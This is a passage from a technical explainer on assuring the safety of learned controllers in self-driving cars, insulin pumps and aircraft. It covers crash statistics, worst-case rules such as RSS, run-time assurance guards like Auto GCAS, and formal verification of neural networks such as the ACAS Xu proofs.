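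The comparison has some weaknesses. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries but can't explain why airbags also deployed much less often. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from short written accounts which crashes people would have reported. They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The result can't be extended to other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, they don't publish their driverless mileage.

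Software updates are a more fundamental problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the driving software resets the count of test miles to zero. They don't think simulation solves this, because a simulator that correctly predicts the old software's crashes may not model how people react to an odd manoeuvre by the new software. Waymo pools the miles of many software releases because each release has too few on its own. The pooled crash rate is therefore good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a version, and later uses the crash statistics to check that process.

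### A worst-case rule for the road

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a worst-case rule instead, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows another must keep at least the distance

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rule assumes that the front car brakes at up to b_max. The rear car may keep accelerating at a for its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car still travels. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car must stay at least about 40 metres behind.

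As with the limit on the wind, the guarantee holds only if these numbers are right, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle them with regulators. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car runs into it at 14 m/s. Preventing that collision would take a gap of 65 metres, which other drivers would keep pulling into.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following the rule don't collide along their direction of travel. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that a car too close to brake in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle, so the rule is cautious in that respect.

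Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car is never in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. If every road user obeyed the rules, there would be no accidents, but human drivers do not always obey them.

The guarantee also covers only the car's decisions. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to show statistically a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, using redundant sensing systems and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. If two systems each independently miss a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, both will miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. About 100,000 hours without a miss would be enough to support that rate for each system, but not to show that the systems fail independently,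 since heavy rain, for example, could affect both.

Crash statistics reflect whatever happens in real traffic, including sensor errors and reckless drivers, so they don't require assumptions about braking or independence. This is a major reason self-driving services rely on them. But the evidence arrives only after the cars are on the road.

### Insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery closely resembles keeping an aircraft above its floor. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it to a person with diabetes. Too much insulin can make the patient lose consciousness or die, so the algorithm has to keep glucose above a floor, usually 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

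Injected insulin goes on working for hours, much as a diving aircraft keeps sinking after the controller commands a climb. Let G be the glucose level, I the insulin still active in the body, and S the drop in glucose that each unit causes. Ignoring meals and the glucose that the liver releases, the patient stays above the floor if

G − S·I ≥ 70

At 180 mg/dL with S = 40, up to 2.75 units may be active. But exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If S rises to 50, the same 2.75 units would bring glucose down to about 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. A worst-case rule would have to use S = 50 and allow only 2.2 units.

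Manufacturers of insulin pumps set hard limits on doses and have the software stop the pump when it predicts low glucose. A maximum of 3 units an hour limits the damage a faulty algorithm can do, but it doesn't prove the system is safe, since 3 units may be too much for a small child.

Clinical trials provide the rest of the evidence. In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 112 patients used an automated system and 56 used a sensor and pump without automation. The automated group's time in the desired glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's barely changed. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose. Because the automated group's use totaled 56 patient-years, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that such episodes occur less than once in about 19 patient-years, or 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This upper bound is 6,000 times aviation's limit, but patients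 who choose their own doses also have severe episodes.

Some approved systems already learn in service. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the patient's daily insulin need whenever the patient changes the disposable pump, about every three days. It adjusts a few numbers within a fixed algorithm, so it is much easier to assess than a neural network that can change all its weights.

For larger changes, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining a glucose predictor on new data if its errors on a separate test set stay below a stated limit. Extending the device to a new group of patients would normally need a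 new application. The FDA's guidance also allows plans to cover changes that the software makes automatically, which may differ between devices. Aviation has no comparable procedure for a controller that learns in flight.

### Why the sectors differ

A single reactor accident can drive 100,000 people from their homes, and an airliner crash can kill hundreds, so a good average safety record is little comfort after one accident. Most car crashes harm at most a few people, and an insulin overdose harms one. Even so, Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to end the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise.

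Sectors also differ in whether a failing system can stop safely. Most road vehicles can pull over, though a stationary car isn't entirely safe. In 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car had already stopped. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and over an ocean it may be three hours from a runway. A reactor can end its chain reaction within seconds, but a day later the fuel still gives off heat at about 0.5% of full power and needs cooling. An insulin pump can stop immediately. The insulin already delivered keeps lowering the patient's blood sugar, but the patient can eat sugar to counter it.

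Statistics are also more useful where there are more data and the target is less strict. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers after a few million miles, at least for minor crashes. Showing that reactors have a core-damage rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, but the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 in total.

People accept more risk when they also get the benefit. A patient who chooses an insulin pump bears most of its risk and gains better control of their diabetes. People who live near a reactor usually did not choose it. Self-driving cars pose a risk both to passengers, who choose to ride, and to pedestrians, who have no choice.

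Four sectors are too few to tell which of these factors matters most, especially as several of them favor similar requirements for nuclear plants and airliners. Within aviation, a small drone over an empty field can land almost anywhere and puts few people at risk, which fits the FAA's willingness, described earlier, to accept a lower assurance level for drones than for airliners.

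## Can a conventional safety system guard a learned controller?

A conventional safety system can guard a learned controller if conventional sensors can detect danger early enough for a simple manoeuvre to avert it. In this arrangement, usually called run-time assurance, an untrusted controller operates the system, a trusted monitor checks for danger, and a trusted backup takes over when necessary. The guarantee then depends on the monitor, the backup and the timing of the switch to it, not on what the controller has learned or whether it is still learning.

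### From the learned command to the backup

Suppose a neural network commands the climb rate of the aircraft above its floor, and the backup is a few lines of conventional code that command a steady climb. Every half second, the system goes through the same steps:

1. The network reads the sensors and outputs a climb rate.
2. The monitor compares the aircraft's height with a trigger height, using only data that engineers trust.
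3. Above the trigger height, the switch passes on the network's command. At or below it, the switch passes on the backup's command instead.
4. The backup then stays in control until the aircraft meets a return condition, such as ten seconds above 120 metres.

The condition for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the trigger. If the network regained control right at the trigger height, it could immediately descend again, and the two controllers would alternate every half second, which engineers call chattering. A designer may also treat several takeovers by the backup as a sign that the network is probably faulty, and have the backup keep control for the rest of the flight.

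### Simplex and the ASTM standard

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without stopping the system. A new controller operated the system only while the system's state stayed inside a region from which an older, well-understood controller could recover. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a second controller based on the simpler control laws of the 747 behind its sophisticated main flight-control software.

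The standards organisation ASTM International published a version for aircraft in 2017. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its term for the untrusted part is "complex function", which covers anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance, from a neural network to a component bought from a car supplier. Only the trusted parts must meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment requires. These are the monitor, the switch, one or more backups and an "input manager".

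A monitor needs accurate data, so the input manager discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks whether separate measurements are consistent with each other. If the altimeter shows a loss of 50 metres in a tenth of a second while the other sensors show a steady climb, at least one of them is wrong.

The standard uses two boundaries. For the aircraft, the outer one is the floor and the inner one is the trigger height. If a persistent downdraught keeps the aircraft between the two, the backup stays in control, and the standard counts this as safe operation. Crossing the outer boundary means the whole arrangement has failed.

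In the standard, ASTM envisages upgrades to the complex function after certification, with few changes to the approval. This is one attraction for developers of learned controllers, because in ordinary certification every retrained network is a new version that needs its own assurance. An appendix applies the architecture to a neural network that adapts the flight control of an unmanned aircraft. But ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

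ASTM lists this edition as active. The standard is intended for drones and states only that it may apply to parts of manned aircraft certification. It cannot determine how regulators will treat the network. As described earlier, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system.

### How high the trigger must be

The proof holds only if the backup can keep the aircraft safe starting from any state in which the monitor may switch to it. ASTM expresses this condition as an overlap between two sets: the states in which the monitor can detect trouble and the states in which a backup can deal with it. Designers may use the system only inside this overlap. For example, if the altimeter is unreliable over steep terrain, flight over such terrain falls outside the overlap, no matter how well the backup climbs.

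Suppose the aircraft never sinks faster than 25 m/s, whatever the network commands and whatever the permitted wind does. The monitor checks the height every 0.5 seconds, and after it triggers, the backup needs 2 seconds to stop the descent. In the worst case, the aircraft passes the trigger height just after a check. It can then sink for half a second before the monitor reacts and for another 2 seconds before the descent stops:

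25 × (0.5 + 2) = 62.5 metres

The trigger height must therefore be at least 62.5 metres. Checking ten times a second would lower it only to 52.5 metres, while halving the recovery delay would lower it to 37.5 metres. Allowing for an altimeter error of up to 5 metres would raise it by 5 metres. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

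If the 2 seconds pass before the pull-up begins, the aircraft loses another 78 metres while it stops sinking, assuming the acceleration of 4 m/s² from the earlier example. The trigger height then rises to about 141 metres.

A fixed trigger at 141 metres would interrupt many harmless descents. The monitor can instead calculate the trigger from the current sink rate, as long as it allows for what the network might do next. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 3 m/s, including the worst downdraught. In the 2.5 seconds before the pull-up, the network could push it down at full acceleration. The aircraft would lose 20 metres and reach a sink rate of 13 m/s. It would lose another 21 metres during the pull-up, so a trigger at about 41 metres is enough for this aircraft.

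The safety proof then proceeds from one check to the next. If the aircraft is above its trigger height at a check, it can still recover after the next one, whatever the network commands in between. If it is at or below that height, the backup takes over in time to keep it above the floor.

### Switching, filtering and blending

A switch does not intervene until late, and then it removes all of the learned controller's authority. If the trigger is at 62.5 metres, the aircraft may descend rapidly at 63 metres but must climb at 62. The continuous safety filter described earlier intervenes sooner but changes the controller's commands less. With α = 0.1 and a possible downdraught of 5 m/s, it starts to restrict a commanded descent of 20 m/s at 250 metres, then gradually reduces the permitted rate.

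The filter is smoother, but it requires a barrier function that is valid within the limits of the controls, and Molnar and colleagues leave that problem to future work. A switch requires only a backup and a way to predict where the backup will take the aircraft, so it is easier to add to a controller whose inner workings nobody understands.

Singletary and colleagues use a compromise. Let u_L be the learned controller's (or pilot's) command and u_b the backup's. The aircraft receives

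u = (1 − λ) u_L + λ u_b, with λ = e^(−βh)

where h is the margin that would remain if the backup took over now, and β sets how suddenly the backup's share λ grows. Far from the edge, λ is almost zero. At the edge it is 1, so the backup has full control exactly where the proof needs it. The method uses only the value of h, while a barrier filter also needs its slope, which is expensive to compute for a backup manoeuvre with many state variables.

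For the aircraft that can change its climb rate instantly, let β = 0.02 per metre and let the backup command a climb of 5 m/s. In calm air, a controller that keeps commanding a descent of 10 m/s brings the aircraft down to about 20 metres, where λ is two thirds and the two commands cancel out. A commanded descent of 25 m/s brings it down to 9 metres. The blend also interferes when it doesn't need to. At 100 metres, it already reduces a commanded descent of 10 m/s to 8 m/s.

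### Auto GCAS

Run-time assurance already saves lives on fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is the pilot. High g-forces can make a pilot lose consciousness, and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths have come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and the US Air Force put it into service in late 2014.

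The ground collision avoidance system combines the aircraft's position, a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example. In that example, the pilot is the complex function and regains control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

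Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. A recovery is a nuisance if it starts while an alert pilot would still have pulled up in time, so the system waits until late and then pulls up hard. An aircraft sinking at 100 m/s needs roughly 130 metres of height to stop its descent at 5 g but 510 metres at 2 g. Airliners have to withstand only 2.5 g in manoeuvres, so a similar system on an airliner would need about 340 metres at the same sink rate and would have to intervene earlier.

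Air Combat Command reports that in tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. By the counting formula, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.18% of similar recoveries fail. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this kind.

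A safety system that prevents 98% of crashes is excellent for assisting a pilot who rarely needs it, but it would not be enough as the only protection for a learned controller that flew towards the ground once a week.

Militaries are still adding the system to more aircraft. It reached the F-35 in 2019, according to AFRL. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

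### Fourteen tests on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested the blending method on VISTA, an F-16 test aircraft that AI software can fly, though a human pilot flew it in these tests. They and the US Air Force Test Pilot School completed 14 test scenarios in five flights. As far as the researchers know, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

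The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its altitude. The same turn therefore works for the fence, the altitude floor and a ceiling 4,000 feet above the floor. In the altitude test, the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the software kept the aircraft within both limits without taking full control.

The software needed almost full control at the fence. When the pilot flew straight at the fence, the software banked the jet until it was flying parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, and the software blocked nearly all of the command. In later tests it enforced the fence, the floor and a limit of 4 g together, once during ten minutes of repeated attempts to break them. The limits left little room to spare. At one point the jet banked at 75 degrees, an angle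 at which an aircraft needs 3.9 g to hold its altitude.

The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the fence in every test. To prevent the small g-limit violations mentioned earlier, Singletary and colleagues suggest limiting the commanded load factor more tightly or modelling the actuators in more detail.

Other problems are harder to fix. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down because the backup's share of control rose and fell. Giving the backup a larger share would reduce the bouncing, but the team had decided to leave the pilot as much authority as possible. The software also intervened relatively far above the floor, as blending tends to do. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and the software did not prevent this because a guard enforces only the limits its designers specify, and they had specified none related to speed.

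Fourteen successes alone would give 95% confidence only that fewer than 19% of similar tests fail. The flights are more valuable as a check on the simplified model behind the proof. They also did not involve a learned controller. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding substitute, but a neural network could change its commands much faster than a pilot can.

### Drones with poor satellite navigation

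*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested guards on a learned controller, though only in simulation. In each run, about 65 delivery drones flew along crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a neural network on each drone chose whether the drone should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The network had learned to keep drones at least 100 metres apart, but it had trained only with accurate positions. In the tests, an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres in each direction and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, so that dangerous encounters looked harmless.

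The researchers compared two guards. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported data. The action filter then checked the network's command against a barrier function for that situation and replaced any command that failed the check. The observation filter fed the network the most dangerous situation in place of the reported one and left the resulting command unchanged.

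The action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter reduced the average number of approaches within 100 metres from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. With accurate navigation, the average rose from 0.02 to 0.08, but this could be chance because it is only about 2 approaches against 8 in 100 runs. The filter helped little when it was set for too small a navigation error, and it caused false alarms when it was set for the largest possible error.

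Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The network had learned to resolve encounters over many steps, but the barrier function covered only the next second, so replacing single commands disrupted the network's sequence of speed changes. When the barrier function gave the most weight to closing speed, the action filter performed worse than no filter.

They still think the action filter has one advantage, because it can offer a formal guarantee whatever the network does. The observation filter can't, since it relies on the network to respond well. But the action filter's guarantee did not hold in simulation. Drones still came too close even though the filter almost always found a command that satisfied its condition, so some premise of the theorem must have been false. One possible reason is that the filter predicted each encounter as if the other drone would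 keep its speed, although all the drones kept adjusting theirs.

The study is a warning against adding a hand-made barrier to a finished controller and assuming that the result is safer. It doesn't show that action filters fail in general. These drones could only change speed, in coarse steps, and had no backup manoeuvre that was known to work. (A later section covers wrong sensor data in more detail.)

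### The FAA's three questions

The FAA's roadmap lists three questions that research on run-time assurance must answer. The FAA leaves them open, but the evidence so far allows partial answers.

**Was the evaluation model designed correctly?** The monitor uses this model to judge whether the situation is safe. The model is much easier to check than a neural network. In the example, it consists of a maximum sink rate, a checking interval and a recovery delay, all of which engineers can measure in flight. It only has to predict the worst that the network could do before the backup takes effect. But simple models leave things out, such as wind and changes in airspeed in the F-16 model and the other drones' reactions in the drone model. Engineers should therefore compare the predicted height loss with the measured one in many deliberate recoveries, including some in rough air.

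Even a backup that is guaranteed to be safe can't be used all the time, because it does only one thing. A steady climb keeps the aircraft above its floor but never takes it to its destination. The F-16's backup turns it around, and a 5 g pull-up every few minutes would be unbearable. The backup may also protect against only one hazard, since an aircraft that climbs away from the ground may climb into other traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in nuclear plants, where an emergency shutdown is safe but disruptive and expensive. Plants therefore have an intermediate system that brings the reactor back within limits, so that a shutdown is rarely necessary.

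The question is still a good test of a proposed design. If the backup could fly the whole route almost as well as the network, the airline should use the backup alone. A fault in a backup that rarely acts can stay hidden for a long time, so mechanics have to test it regularly.

An accident happens only if the network needs rescuing and the backup fails to rescue it. If the network needs one rescue every 100 hours, an accident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows one failure in ten million rescues. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 30 million rescues without a failure. If a test had 1,670 recoveries, as many as the Auto GCAS test, and no failures, it would show only that accidents happen at most about once every 56,000 hours. A better network that needed one rescue every 10,000 hours would require only 300,000 successful tests to meet the 10⁻⁹ target.

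The tests must also reproduce the conditions in which the backup would take over. A downdraught that pushes the aircraft to its trigger height may also be too strong for the backup to outclimb, so testing recoveries in calm air would make the backup look better than it is.

Most of the confidence must therefore come from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby note that very strong claims are possible for a system whose guard is so well assured that it may contain no faults. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that the guard has no design faults, and it must override the network on one flight in a thousand. The risk of an accident from a design fault in the guard is then at most one in a million per flight, even if a faulty guard would fail every time. Such confidence is plausible for a short program that compares two heights, but it doesn't cover broken hardware or a wrong assumption about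 the wind.

An airline can also learn from the rescues. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring minor violations as early warnings. If the safety system has to rescue the network twice as often after an update, something has gone wrong, even if every rescue succeeded.

### Guards that need learned perception

This approach assumes that the guard can sense the danger without machine learning, which Bloomfield and Rushby argue is often impossible. A conventional navigation system can determine whether a drone is inside its permitted airspace, so engineers can assure the whole guard by conventional means. But a guard that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise them, and the software that does this well is itself learned. If that software misidentifies what is on the road, the guard may fail even when its rules are correct.

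In the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, the car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would also have lacked a correct prediction of her path.

The guard could have its own sensors and learned software. Two different systems are usually more reliable than one, but as with the redundant programs discussed earlier, nobody can show by testing that they fail independently. Another option is a crude guard without machine learning, such as radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure it, but it covers only some hazards, and if it brakes hard for every cardboard box, it endangers the traffic behind.

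Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a second, more cautious learned system that handles most problems smoothly, so that the crude guard acts only when both learned systems have failed. The safety claim depends only on the crude guard, and the second system just has to make the guard's interventions rare enough to be tolerable. They also suggest using several simple guards for different conditions, such as one for dense traffic and another for motorways. Sometimes it is easier to change the task, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

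Aviation has an advantage in guarding learned controllers because many of its limits, including the height floor, concern height, position, speed and load, which aircraft already measure with conventional instruments. Landing with a camera is harder to guard. If a network picks out the runway in the image, a conventional guard can compare the result with radio guidance or a surveyed position, but at an airfield with neither, the guard would have to recognise the runway itself.

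## Can the learned controller itself be proved safe?

Engineers can prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a range, and for small networks this now takes minutes. Proving that the aircraft stays safe is harder because the proof must also cover how the aircraft and the air respond to those outputs. Another approach is to prove a set of conventional controllers safe beforehand and let the learning algorithm choose only among them. Neither guarantee depends on a guard taking over in time.

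### A proof about two neurons

Most networks that engineers try to verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each of these neurons calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. As long as no neuron changes state, the whole network is a linear formula.

Suppose a network with two neurons turns the height z into a climb command u:

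n₁ = max(0, z − 10)

n₂ = max(0, z − 30)

u = 6.5 − 0.2n₁ + 0.1n₂

The team wants to prove that the network obeys the earlier barrier rule, u ≥ 5 − 0.1z, at every height from 0 to 100 metres. This means that the margin

m = u − (5 − 0.1z) = 1.5 + 0.1z − 0.2n₁ + 0.1n₂

must never be negative. One way is to go through every combination of active and inactive neurons:

| n₁ | n₂ | Heights | Margin | Smallest value |
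|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 10 m | 1.5 + 0.1z | 1.5 |
| Active | Inactive | 10 to 30 m | 3.5 − 0.1z | 0.5 |
| Active | Active | 30 to 100 m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

The margin is always at least 0.5 m/s, so the rule holds at every height in the range, including those between test points. But the number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

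A faster method, bound propagation, calculates limits on each neuron's output and passes them to the next layer. Here n₁ lies between 0 and 90 and n₂ between 0 and 70. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives m ≥ 1.5 + 0 − 18 + 0 = −16.5. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines a height of 0 metres in one term with a height of 100 metres in another.

The limits become much tighter if they depend on z. Over this range, n₁ is at most 0.9z, and n₂ is at least 0.8(z − 30). Substituting these limits cancels the z terms and leaves m ≥ −0.9. This still isn't a proof, so the verifier splits n₁ into its two cases, inactive and active. If n₁ is inactive, the height is at most 10 metres, so n₂ is inactive too and m ≥ 1.5. If n₁ is active, it equals z − 10 exactly, and since n₂ is never less than z − 30, m ≥ 0.5. Because m is positive in both cases, the proof is complete without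 splitting n₂.

This combination is called branch and bound. The best current verifiers optimise the slopes of such lines (0.8 in the example) and process thousands of cases in parallel on graphics processors.

### ACAS Xu in 2017

The best-known test case comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which tells an aircraft to turn left or right. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than 3 megabytes total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It uses the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds to score five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

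*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Earlier evaluation had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors in cases that were not simulated. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, then repairs it, and splits the neuron into cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

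One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Proving this for one network took 5.4 hours. Another was that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Proving this for 42 networks took 7.8 hours. The longest proof concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. It took 4.6 days for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

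After 11 hours, the program found an input that violated one property. In this input, the aircraft had a large vertical separation from the intruder, and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should have repeated that advisory or reported "clear of conflict", but it did neither. Simulations had already shown this disagreement with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

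Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The requirement was wrong, which a verifier can't detect.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of verifiers compare them in a yearly competition, which attracted 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Three of them answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those on which the 2017 program had run out of time, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

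A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, which recognises images, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of its properties. Properties of image networks usually concern small changes to one picture, which leave most neurons in a known state. A controller has to behave well over its whole operating range, where many more neurons can change state.

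Verifiers can still fail on much smaller networks. On a set of image-recognition problems chosen to be difficult, the best tool solved 38 of 60. On 45 traffic-sign recognition problems, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave more than 3,100 correct answers and one that the organisers counted as incorrect. The tool in fourth place gave 94 incorrect answers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier.

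### From the network to the flight

The two-neuron network satisfies the barrier rule, which is enough to keep the aircraft above its floor if the aircraft can change its climb rate instantly and the downdraught never exceeds 5 m/s. The rule is not enough for an aircraft with inertia, which may have too little height left to recover from a steep dive even if the network commands the correct climb rate.

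*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 survey, treats verifying a network and verifying a control system that contains one as separate problems. For a control system, the requirement concerns the aircraft's states, not the network's output.

In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters involving the ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that followed each advisory immediately, and intruders that flew straight, they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, steered the aircraft into a collision. The earlier proofs were correct, but none of them covered a sequence of advisories.

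The usual method for whole flights, closed-loop reachability, works forwards:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Calculate limits on the network's commands for that set.
3. Use the equation of motion to find a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach by the next time step, in any permitted wind.
4. Check that this set lies entirely within the safe set, and repeat.

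Each calculated set must contain every state the system can reach, so it is usually larger than the true set, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the aircraft without inertia starts between 60 and 80 metres in still air, and the two-neuron network updates its command once a second. At these heights, the command is 5.5 − 0.1z, so the next height is 0.9z + 5.5. The aircraft settles towards 55 metres from any starting height in the range, and the range of possible heights shrinks by 10% a second.

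A simple reachability tool treats the height and the command as independent, so it allows for an aircraft at 60 metres receiving the command meant for 80 metres. The range of heights it calculates therefore grows by 10% a second, while the real range shrinks. After 10 seconds the real heights span 7 metres, but the calculated ones span 52. After 19 seconds the calculated range includes heights below the floor, so the tool can't prove safety, even though no real flight would drop below 55 metres.

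*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two ways existing tools deal with this problem. Some follow sets of states forwards in time and lose too much precision. Others turn the network and the equation of motion into one large optimisation problem, which is more precise but doesn't scale to large networks.

Their own program, CLIPPER, chains together copies of the network and the equation of motion, one of each per time step. It applies branch and bound to the whole chain, so it keeps track of which command belongs to which height. If the limits are too loose, it can split a neuron into cases, or divide the range of a state variable and approximate the aircraft's motion more closely in each part. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

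Such a result holds only for the number of steps calculated. To cover a flight of any length, the verifier has to prove forward invariance by checking a function like h for every state in a bounded region. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, each combining the controller, the equation of motion and a learned safety function in a single network. Three tools answered all of them, proving six safety functions correct and six incorrect. But the systems had only two to six state variables, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

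Cameras make proof harder still, because a proof about the flight then needs a model of which images the aircraft could see. Finding failures is easier than proving safety. NASA's Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, mentions a case study with Boeing that generated scenarios in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation, so the order of additions can change the last digits. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a limit may become valid or invalid depending on how a particular computer runs the network. Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in their verifier and corrected it when it grew too large, but they say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

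For the two-neuron network, ordinary rounding errors are tiny compared with the margin of 0.5 m/s. Converting the network for a small avionics processor can have a larger effect. If the processor stores weights only in multiples of 1/128, the weights 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.203 and 0.102, and the margin at 100 metres falls to 0.33 m/s. If the requirement also covered greater heights, the converted network would violate it above 310 metres, although the original would satisfy it at any height.

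The team can avoid this problem by verifying the converted network and requiring a margin larger than the remaining rounding error. Brat lists a NASA tool, PRECiSA, that calculates limits on such errors from a program's code. PyRAT, one of the three tools that solved all the ACAS Xu problems, is designed to allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Learning among controllers already proved safe

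Engineers can avoid verifying the network if it only chooses among controllers already known to be safe. For the aircraft without inertia, the choices could be u = 5 − 0.05z, u = 5 − 0.1z and u = 5 − 0.2z. All three command a climb of 5 m/s at the floor, so switching among them is safe in any downdraught up to 5 m/s.

With more state variables, it isn't enough for each controller to be safe by itself. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* applied the idea to a quadrotor, but its proof gave each controller its own safe region. A state inside one controller's region may lie outside another's. Switching back and forth can then increase the error, even if each controller alone would reduce it. No simulated run was unsafe, even when the program picked controllers at random, but the proof did not cover switching.

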